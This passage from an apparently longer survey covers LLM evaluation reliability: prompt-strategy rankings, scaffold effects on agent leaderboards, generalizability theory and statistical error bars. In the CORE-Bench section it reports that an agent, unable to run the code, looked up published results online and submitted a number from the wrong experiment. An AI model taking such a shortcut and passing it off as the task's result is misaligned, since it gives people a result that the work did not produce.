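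The scoring method can also reverse the order of strategies. Naikar and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluating Prompting Strategies for Chart Question Answering with Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 1,200 questions about the data behind charts. They scored each answer once by whether it gave the correct fact and once by whether it matched the expected text exactly:

| Strategy | Correct fact | Exact match |
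|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 69.8% | 60.7% |
| Few-shot | 72.3% | 64.7% |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 72.2% | 61.4% |
| Few-shot chain of thought | **77.0%** | 57.9% |

Few-shot chain of thought ranked first on correctness and last on exact match for all three models. Its examples seem to have helped the models reason but also led them to phrase their answers more loosely. It would be the better choice when a person will read the answers, but ordinary few-shot examples would work better when the answers go straight into other software.

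The strategy also changed how the models ranked. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the three with ordinary few-shot examples (70.3%, against 74.5% for GPT-4) and the highest with few-shot chain of thought (78.2%, against 76.9%). The 1.3-point gap with chain of thought could be due to chance.

### Why asking for reasoning helps less than it did

Chain of thought became a standard way to test models after its early successes, but its benefits were always uneven. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared it with direct answers for 14 models on 20 datasets and pooled earlier published results. The gains were large mainly in maths and formal logic. On MMLU, accuracy was almost the same with and without chain of thought unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, which usually indicates a calculation.

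Since then, developers have trained models to reason step by step without being asked. One common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) credits with producing the current reasoning models. Software checks the model's answers and rewards only the correct ones. Responses that work through the problem are correct more often, so the model learns to write out its reasoning. Many models without this training also learn from datasets of step-by-step solutions. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that these models reason in steps even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and suggests that an explicit instruction may now interfere with what they would do anyway.

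Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, measured how much asking a model to think step by step still helps. In models without built-in reasoning, the request modestly improved average performance but made answers more variable, so a model could occasionally miss questions that it always got right without the request. In reasoning models, the gains were marginal and responses took 20% to 80% longer. They conclude that the benefit may not justify the extra time.

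The quantum programming results seem to point the other way. Three models did best with chain of thought, and Cruz-Benito and Faro classed two of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, as reasoning models. They suggest asking such models to reason and giving most others examples. But gpt-oss-20B also reasons before it answers, and it scored 5.4 points lower with chain of thought than with its best other prompt. Three cases among 16 models, with one run each, are not enough to establish a rule about which models benefit.

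The decline matters for rankings because asking models to reason helps some more than others, as the reversal between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 Mini on MMLU-Pro illustrated. When a benchmark mixes older and newer models, either including the request or leaving it out favors some models over others.

### Why the top prompt keeps changing

Even with one model and one task, a developer may struggle to identify the best prompt. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* describes a test of 20 prompts per task on GSM8K and MMLU, using three small open models (Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B). The prompts differed in their instructions, guidance on reasoning and limits on the form of the answer. The researchers ranked them on five random samples of questions, using sample sizes of 50, 100 and 200. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the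 questions changed between samples.

Across five samples of 200 GSM8K questions, Phi's prompt rankings had an average Spearman's rho of 0.91, but three different prompts came first, and only two of the ten pairs of samples had the same winner. For Mistral on MMLU, where rho was 0.60, each of the five samples had a different winner. The researchers explain that the poor prompts stayed near the bottom, which kept the correlation high, while the good ones had similar scores and changed order from sample to sample. A developer can therefore discard the poor prompts with some confidence, but coming first is weak evidence that a prompt is better than the other good ones.

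In the results table, GSM8K gave steadier rankings than MMLU for Mistral and Phi at every sample size. MMLU was steadier only for Qwen, whose average rho with 200 questions was 0.86 on MMLU and 0.67 on GSM8K. These results contradict the claim in the text that MMLU gives steadier rankings than GSM8K.

To make the choice more reliable, the researchers propose a rule that penalises prompts with erratic scores. For each prompt it calculates a lower confidence bound,

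LCB = mean score − z × σ / √K,

where σ is the standard deviation of the prompt's scores across K samples and z sets the strength of the penalty. The developer picks the prompt with the highest bound. Suppose prompt A averages 72% over four samples with a standard deviation of 8 points, and prompt B averages 70% with a standard deviation of 2. With z = 1, the bounds are 72 − 8/2 = 68 for A and 70 − 2/2 = 69 for B, so the rule picks B although A has the higher average.

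The researchers tested the rule by using it to choose a prompt on four of the samples and scoring that prompt on the fifth, repeating this until each sample had been the test once. For every combination of model, task and sample size, they compared the rule with choosing the prompt that had the highest average. The rule did better in 6 of the 18 combinations, worse in 4 and the same in 8. Its average advantage was 0.4 points, all of it from one combination, Qwen on samples of 50 GSM8K questions, where accuracy rose from 22.8% to 31.2%. The researchers write that the rule always matched or improved on the simple average on GSM8K, but their table shows that it did worse in two of the nine GSM8K combinations.

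One weakness of the rule is that it penalises variation irrelevant to the choice between prompts. All 20 prompts were tested on the same questions, so differences in difficulty between samples add to every prompt's standard deviation. The rule does not measure how much the difference between two prompts varies from sample to sample, which is what matters for the choice.

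## How much of an agent ranking belongs to the model?

An agent leaderboard ranks combinations of a model and a scaffold, usually reliably. It is much less reliable as a ranking of the models alone, because models often change order when the scaffold changes. How often this happens varies widely between benchmarks.

### Six models in three scaffolds

The most direct test keeps the models and tasks fixed and changes only the scaffold. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in *AgencyBench*, a benchmark of 32 scenarios, such as building a board game in stages, that take about 90 tool calls on average. They ran ten of the scenarios on three scaffolds: their own, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and OpenAI's Agents SDK (an SDK is a software kit for developers). Scores are the percentage of marking criteria each model met, with first place in bold.

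| Model | Researchers' scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | **57.4** | 53.5 | **58.7** |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | **71.3** | 47.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in the kit from its maker, Anthropic, and Kimi K2 Thinking lost 12.8 points in OpenAI's. Five of the 15 pairs of models changed order between the researchers' scaffold and Anthropic's kit. MiniMax-M2, for example, rose from fifth place to second.

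Differences between the models' averages still account for most of the variance among the 18 scores (58%), while differences between the scaffolds' averages account for 13%. The other 29% comes from chance and from interaction between models and scaffolds, and only this part can change the models' order from one scaffold to another. The experiment has only ten scenarios and one score for each combination, so it cannot separate interaction from chance.

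Li and colleagues see a home advantage, in which a model does best with the tools its developer designed for it. Most of the evidence for this comes from Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points with OpenAI's tools, while two Chinese models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, gained 8.6 and 10.6 with Anthropic's. Li and colleagues suggest that the developers of those two models may have trained them to work with Anthropic's tools.

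### How a scaffold changes the work

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce a particular result. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected errors in the benchmark and ran several models in up to three scaffolds each. These are the numbers of tasks solved, out of 39, by two of the models:

| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
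|---|---|---|
| The maker's own (Codex CLI or Claude Code) | 37 | 36 |
| OpenCode | 33 | 32 |
| CORE-Agent | 20 | 39 |

GPT-5.4 leads by one task in the first two rows, which is too small a gap to be meaningful, and trails by 19 in the third. The reasoning settings varied somewhat between rows, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in Codex CLI and CORE-Agent, so the setting doesn't explain its fall from 37 to 20. Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent than in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a model doesn't always do best in its own developer's agent.

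One task shows how such an interaction can arise. The agent had to run a program that classifies data, then report a measure of its accuracy. In CORE-Agent, both models found that the links to the data were broken. Opus 4.6 repaired the links, ran the program and got the right answer. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 ran the same program, worked out why it crashed, changed one setting and succeeded.

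The scaffold also affected how models got their answers. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a chart in 1% of cases in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 did so in 3% of cases in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. These readings were right 93% of the time when the paper's code had run properly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

When the code failed, agents that repaired the specific fault succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for agents that rewrote the program from scratch. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where different runs tried both approaches, which suggests that it isn't just a result of task difficulty, though agents might rewrite more often on harder tasks. Agents made direct repairs 82% of the time in Codex CLI and 49% of the time in CORE-Agent.

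A model can also get the same score in two scaffolds by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks in OpenCode and 32 in CORE-Agent, but the results differed on 12 tasks, and it failed only one task in both. If the seven failures in each scaffold had fallen at random, the results would have differed on about 11 or 12 tasks, so failing a task in one scaffold barely predicted failing it in the other. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since two runs in the same scaffold can also differ. Extended reasoning, which was on only in OpenCode, may also have contributed.

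### Scores from public leaderboards

Public results cover more scaffolds but are less controlled. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% with the SWE-agent scaffold to 53.6% with PatchPilot. GPT-4o scored from 23.2% with SWE-agent to 38.8% with Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model choose its actions.

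Claude beat GPT-4o by 10 points when both used SWE-agent and by 12 when both used Agentless. But a leaderboard that listed Claude with SWE-agent and GPT-4o with Agentless would have put GPT-4o ahead, 38.8% to 33.6%. Such a reversal can happen without any interaction between model and scaffold, because a scaffold that helps every model equally can still change their order if only some of them use it. Many agent leaderboards accept any combination a team submits, so their rankings can be reversed with or without an interaction.

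The survey's range for Claude Opus, 73.2% to 77.6% among open scaffolds, comes from a table row that combines two models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The lowest score belongs to Opus 4. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, which is only about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with OpenHands, a much larger system. That is a difference of four tasks, so elaborate scaffolds do not always help a strong model much.

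Guo and colleagues also examined the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in a scaffold called Meta-Harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% in Google's Gemini CLI and 80.2% in TongAgents. Both models did worst in their own maker's scaffold, so models do not always benefit from running in it.

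These gaps probably overstate the effect of an ordinary change of scaffold, because they compare the best scaffold with the worst, and some teams design their scaffolds with this benchmark in mind. The submissions also differ in prompts, software versions and computing budgets.

### From no effect of the model to almost no effect of the scaffold

A scaffold can handle so much of a task that the scores give no information about the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) found this in ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. In the original scaffold, ordinary software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. On one task, the submitted data was identical in every run across seven models, from Claude Fable 5 to the much older Llama-3.3-70B.

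The researchers then left those steps to the models. Four of the seven still averaged a perfect 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored zero. GPT-4o-mini submitted nothing and Llama generally failed to assemble a usable submission, so their zeros are not evidence that they made bad decisions about the data.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models on 15 tasks from τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. The benchmark comes with four scaffolds, and switching between them changed a model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another.

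None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers used a sign test, which counts only the tasks that a model solves in one scaffold and fails in the other, and measures how likely such an uneven split would be by chance. Even if a four-task difference came from four tasks that all favoured the same scaffold, that probability would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%, well above the usual 5% threshold. Fifteen tasks are too few to establish that the models really change order.

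The strongest evidence that scaffolds matter little comes from a much larger experiment. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying unknown chemicals. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, each in two scaffolds, one based on ReAct and the other a standard tool-calling loop.

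One study estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from separate test questions, then used these estimates to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the study's statistical model explained, and the scaffold for 1.5%. In nearly every domain, scores also differed more between models than between scaffolds.

This does not contradict the large effects in CORE-Bench and AgencyBench, because a factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the experimenters vary it. Here, both scaffolds were simple loops with the same tools, while the models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the small τ-bench test, the order was reversed, with the scaffold accounting for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%. Neither result gives a share that would hold for other models and scaffolds.

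### Separating the model from the scaffold

Generalizability theory is a method for estimating how well a ranking would hold up under new conditions. Psychologists developed it for measurements such as exams, where a pupil's mark depends partly on the questions and the marker. It splits the variation in scores by source and calculates how much each part would shrink if the test had more questions or more markers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents, with tasks in place of questions and scaffolds in place of markers.

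If every model attempts the same t tasks in the same s scaffolds, the reliability coefficient for ranking the models is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_R/(t × s)).

The terms are variances:

- V_M is the variance between models in their average performance over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind tested. This is what the ranking is supposed to capture.
- V_MT is the model-by-task variance, which is large if different models are good at different tasks.
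- V_MS is the model-by-scaffold variance, which is large if different models suit different scaffolds.
- V_R is the residual, which includes luck in individual runs and any effect specific to one model on one task in one scaffold.

Task difficulty and average scaffold quality do not appear, because they affect all the models equally. Hardy and colleagues measure the variances in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of solving a task. Their statistical model fixes the residual variance on this scale at π²/3, or about 3.29.

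Suppose V_M is 1, V_MT is 1 and V_MS is 0.5. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is

1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/50) = 1/1.586 = 0.63.

Most of the noise comes from the 0.5 for the scaffold, which extra tasks do not reduce:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 17 | 3 | 51 | 0.78 |
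| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.83 |

A tester limited to about 50 runs per model would get a more reliable ranking from 17 tasks in each of three scaffolds than from 50 tasks in one. Even 500 tasks in one scaffold would give a less reliable ranking.

The reliability coefficient is also the expected correlation between models' scores on one set of tasks and scaffolds and their scores on a new set of both. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, two such tests with a reliability of 0.63 would put about 72% of model pairs in the same order. With a reliability of 0.83, they would put about 81% in the same order.

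A similar calculation for the 18 AgencyBench scores gives a reliability of about 0.5 for a ranking from one scaffold and 0.75 for a ranking from the average of three. These estimates are rough because they come from only six models.

The calculation changes if the aim is to rank combinations of model and scaffold. Differences between scaffolds, and in how well each suits a model, then count as signal, and only task-related variation is noise. Suppose also that the average quality of the scaffolds in the example has a variance of 0.5, and that the scaffold-by-task variance is 1. The variance between combinations is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the noise with 50 tasks is (1 + 1 + 3.29)/50 = 0.106. The reliability is 2/2.106 = 0.95, compared with 0.63 for the models alone.

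### Results from nine agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project that runs agents on nine benchmarks under common rules. The data cover 29,923 task attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The table gives the researchers' median reliability estimates.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Models | Models, unlimited tasks | Combinations |
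|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.811 | 0.840 | 0.975 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.628 | 0.683 | 0.987 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.993 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.375 | 0.377 | 0.994 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.210 | 0.935 |
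| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |

The benchmarks rank combinations with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but they rank models alone with a reliability of only 0.148 to 0.841. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability for models by less than 0.1 on every benchmark, and the three benchmarks with the most tasks are among the four least reliable.

A company that plans to use a model in one of the tested scaffolds can rely on the ranking of model and scaffold combinations, at least for tasks like those in the benchmark. If it plans to build its own scaffold, it needs to know which model is better in general, and on most of these benchmarks the ranking is a poor guide to that.

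The researchers also estimated how well the scores from two scaffolds would agree if the same models attempted the same tasks. This agreement, which works like a correlation, ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. Both estimates have wide 95% intervals, from 0.004 to 0.577 for Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 for CORE-Bench Hard.

CORE-Bench has the best agreement between scaffolds, although GPT-5.4 fell from 37 solved tasks to 20 when Nadgir and colleagues changed its scaffold. The scaffolds probably agree this well because the 34 models that HAL tested on CORE-Bench differ greatly in ability. Any agent benchmark will probably be less reliable if testers use it to compare only the leading models, because their abilities span a narrower range (range restriction).

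The analysis also supports the finding that scaffolds affect which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A scaffold can therefore greatly affect success on individual tasks without changing the overall score much.

### How far to trust these estimates

Two or three scaffolds per benchmark are very few for estimating how much scaffolds vary, and on some benchmarks most models ran in only one. On USACO, a set of programming contest problems, 13 models produced 14 model-scaffold combinations, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models did. The estimates for these benchmarks depend heavily on the assumptions in the researchers' statistical model, such as how large they expected the variances to be before they saw the data.

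The formula also treats the tested scaffolds as a random sample of those people might use, but HAL usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one that specialists built for the benchmark. These two may differ from each other more than the scaffolds a buyer would seriously consider. If so, the formula understates how reliable the model ranking is for that buyer.

SciCode's high figure also needs caution because every model solved fewer than 10% of its tasks, and log-odds magnify differences between very low scores. Moving from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds by about as much as moving from 50% to 67%. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives higher reliabilities than an analysis of ordinary percentages when many scores are this low.

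A reliable ranking can also come with unreliable scores. If a new scaffold lowers every model's score by 20 points, the ranking stays the same, but a model that passed a fixed threshold may now fail it. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and for several the estimated reliability of the scores was close to zero.

### Pooling benchmarks

Combining several benchmarks can give a more reliable ranking of models for the same amount of testing. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine HAL benchmarks, instead of drawing them all from one, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

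Their estimates of the variances explain the gain. In log-odds, the variance between models that persists across benchmarks and scaffolds is about 0.61. The part specific to one benchmark is 0.27, the part specific to one scaffold is 0.13, and the part specific to one scaffold on one benchmark is 0.30. Ignoring the noise from individual tasks, a single benchmark with one scaffold has a reliability of

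0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47.

Nine benchmarks divide the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which gives

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.03 + 0.13 + 0.03) = 0.76.

Both figures are slightly above the published ones, as expected, because they exclude task noise. Most of the remaining noise comes from the scaffold (0.13). By the same arithmetic, running all nine benchmarks in three scaffolds would raise the reliability to about 0.88.

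Pooling could also save money. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. The researchers project that 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144. When they repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark at random from the existing data, Spearman's rho with the full ranking averaged 0.93, and the same model came first 83% of the time. These results measure how well a small sample reproduces the full HAL ranking, which may itself be wrong.

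The gain depends on which benchmarks go into the pool. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard lowered the reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, mainly because the CORE-Agent scaffold separates the models clearly there. GPT-5.4 did badly with CORE-Agent in the experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, so some of that separation may reflect how well models suit the scaffold.

The researchers found a similar benefit from pooling in the Harbor Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks from many benchmarks. That evidence is weaker because they could use only 13 of the benchmarks, with three to eight tasks from each.

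A pooled ranking also treats a model's special strength on one benchmark as noise, which makes sense for someone who wants a good general-purpose agent. But someone who wants an agent to browse the web cares about special strength on web tasks, and would do better to test the candidates on those tasks in several scaffolds.

Finally, Hardy and colleagues tested how well their estimates of model ability predict rankings on four other benchmarks, leaving out HAL's version of any benchmark that appeared in both. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79 for their estimates and 0.46 for a simple average of HAL scores. The estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but none of the differences was statistically conclusive. Three of the comparisons covered only six or seven models, and the fourth covered 20. The simple average is also a weak baseline, because only nine of the 54 models had been run on every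 HAL benchmark.

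## Which differences in rank are larger than chance?

On a benchmark of a few hundred questions, a gap of one or two points between two models is usually too small to rule out luck. When researchers calculate the uncertainty of a whole leaderboard, they typically find groups of models that clearly differ from each other, but they can't determine the order within each group. The gap needed to rule out luck depends on the number of questions, how similar the questions are, and whether researchers compare the two models' answers question by question.

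### Luck in the questions and luck in the answers

A score depends partly on which questions the test happens to contain and which answers the model happens to give. Suppose two models have a true accuracy of 70%. The first always solves the same 70% of questions and always fails the rest, while the second has a 70% chance of solving each question. If a tester repeats the same test, the first model gets the same score every time, while the second model's score varies. If the tester draws new questions each time, both scores vary by the same amount.

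Chance varies both models' scores by the same amount because each mark, for either model, is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A mark's squared distance from its mean is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p, so its variance is the average, p(1 − p). Averaging n independent marks divides this variance by n, and taking the square root gives the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n).

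Miller splits the variance of a mark into two parts, here called V_Q and V_A. V_Q is the variance of the model's chance of success across questions, and V_A is the average variance of its answers to a single question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise. The first model in the example has only V_Q and the second has only V_A, and each has a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

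### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 72% on the same 500 questions. Their standard errors are 2.05 and 2.01 points. If the scores were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.05² + 2.01²) = 2.87 points, and the 95% interval for the difference would be 2 points plus or minus 5.6.

The scores are related, however, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. A set of hard questions lowers both scores and affects the difference less. A paired comparison takes this into account by subtracting A's mark from B's on each question and finding the standard error of those differences. This is equivalent to

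SE_difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks. With r = 0.6, the standard error falls to 1.81 points and the interval to plus or minus 3.6. It runs from −1.6 to 5.6, so A could still be the better model.

With a correlation of 0.6, A alone is right on about 36 of the 500 questions and B alone on about 46. The models get the same result on the rest, so those questions don't help show which is better. A fair coin tossed 82 times would split at least as unevenly as 46 to 36 almost a third of the time.

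Readers often check instead whether the two models' own intervals overlap, but that test is too strict. In this example, the intervals would stop overlapping only at a gap of about 8 points, while a paired comparison can detect a gap less than half that size.

### How many questions a small gap needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed, which for one run per question comes to

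n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²,

where δ is the true gap and v is the variance of the difference in marks on a single question. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that an observed gap must reach to be significant at the 5% level. The 0.84 puts the true gap far enough above that threshold for the observed gap to pass it 80% of the time.

In the example, v is 0.165, so detecting a true gap of 2 points takes about 3,200 questions with pairing and about 8,100 without. Detecting a 1-point gap takes four times as many, or almost 13,000 with pairing, which is close to the whole of MMLU. With 500 questions, the number in SWE-bench Verified, the test would detect a true 2-point gap about 20% of the time, and the smallest gap it could detect with 80% power is about 5 points.

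### Questions that come in groups

These formulas treat every question as independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption, for example by asking several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may fail all of them, so ten such questions carry less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* brought the standard correction, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences to language model testing. For each group, the tester adds up how far the marks lie above or below the overall average and squares the total. The tester then adds these squares across groups, takes the square root, and divides by the number of questions to get the clustered standard error. The deviations within a group mostly cancel out if the marks are unrelated, but they accumulate if the marks rise and fall together, which makes the standard error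 larger.

Correcting for related questions can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, while the ordinary formula gave 0.44, so DROP was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, it rose by a tenth.

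For groups of equal size m, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between marks in the same group. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on benchmarks including GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school maths problems from templates. A small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when each draw had ten variants from each of ten templates. With the ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

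A tester with few groups cannot correct this from the test results alone. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories. When Qiu drew 40 tasks from only two of them and calculated intervals by resampling whole repositories, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because one repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from other models' published results. Ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the extra variation for a typical new one to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories.

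### Small benchmarks

The interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent marks approximately follows a bell curve. This approximation can fail badly when a test has few questions. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval has zero width, as if the model's true accuracy were certain to be 100%.

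Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two alternatives for a single score. One is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Its centre is roughly the score the model would have with two more right answers and two more wrong ones, which keeps the interval away from impossible values. The other is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every true accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates this with the results. The updated distribution is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + (right answers) and 1 + (wrong answers), and the interval is its middle 95%. On a 20-question test, the methods give these intervals:

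| Right answers | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% |
| 19 | 85% to 105% | 76% to 99% | 76% to 99% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests for models whose true accuracy they knew. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, slightly less often than they should, but with 3, 10 or 30 questions they did much worse. Bootstrap intervals also did badly. The simulation favored the Bayesian method, because the true accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were still generally at least as reliable as the ordinary ones.

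Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired Bayesian analysis for comparing two models on a small test. It gives the probability that one model is better, which can be more useful than a verdict of "not significant". In the earlier example of 70% against 72%, the probability that B is better would be about 86%, so a buyer choosing between them at the same price should pick B.

### What repeated runs can reduce

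Running a model several times on each question averages out the luck in its answers but not the luck in the choice of questions. With R runs on each of n questions, the variance of a score is

(V_Q + V_A/R)/n.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both parts for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts. For GPT-4.1, V_Q was 0.188 and V_A was 0.055. The standard error of the model's score would be 5.0 points with one run, 4.5 with five and 4.4 with an unlimited number of runs. One run on twice as many problems would reduce it to 3.5.

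Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. Repetition helped so little because a typical model got the same result all five times on about 80% of problems. The gain would be larger on a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty, or at a temperature higher than the 0.3 used in this experiment. Miller calculates that if a model's chances of success were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across problems, repetition could remove up to two thirds of the variance, which would narrow the interval by 42%.

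Repeating the runs can also help more when two models are compared on the same questions, because the pairing has already removed much of the variation due to the choice of questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 59.6% and 59.0%. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between their chances of success on individual problems, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the difference between their scores by about a third, but the interval for either score alone by only about a tenth.

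Marks from repeated runs on the same problem are not independent, so entering them all in the ordinary formula gives an interval of the wrong width. Five runs of GPT-4.1 on 99 problems give 495 marks, and treating these as independent produces an interval 8.6 points wide. The correct width is 18.2 points for GPT-4.1's accuracy on new problems of this kind and 4.1 points for its accuracy on these exact 99.

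Lowering the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repeated runs. It removes the variation between runs, but Miller points out that it can increase the variation between questions by the same amount. For example, a model that would solve one question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may now always solve the first and always fail the second. Lowering the temperature also changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.

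Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs as √(V_A/V_Q × c), where c is the cost of adding a problem divided by the cost of one run. For the median model, the best number is about three if a new problem costs as much as 25 runs. Two or three runs are also enough to estimate V_Q and V_A roughly and see whether more runs are worthwhile.

Some benchmarks use repeated runs to calculate pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, argue for a Bayesian estimate instead. In the simplest case, a model with c right answers in N attempts at a question gets (c + 1)/(N + 2) for that question, and its score is the average over all questions. This score always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so its advantage over a plain average is the credible interval it provides.

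The Bayesian ranking stabilises after fewer runs than the pass@k ranking. Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models up to 80 times on problems from four maths competitions. On one of them, BrUMO, the Bayesian ranking matched the 80-run ranking after an average of 27 runs, while pass@k needed about 49. The comparison favours the Bayesian estimate somewhat, because average accuracy determined the reference ranking. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, so it can separate models with the same average accuracy. A model with a 50% chance on every question and a model that always solves the same half of the questions both average 50%, but their pass@4 scores are 94% and 50%. Someone who can check four attempts and keep one that works has good reason to prefer the first model.

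Hariri and colleagues' intervals account only for random variation in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. On a competition with a few dozen problems, the variation due to which problems were chosen could be much larger.

### From pairs of models to rank intervals

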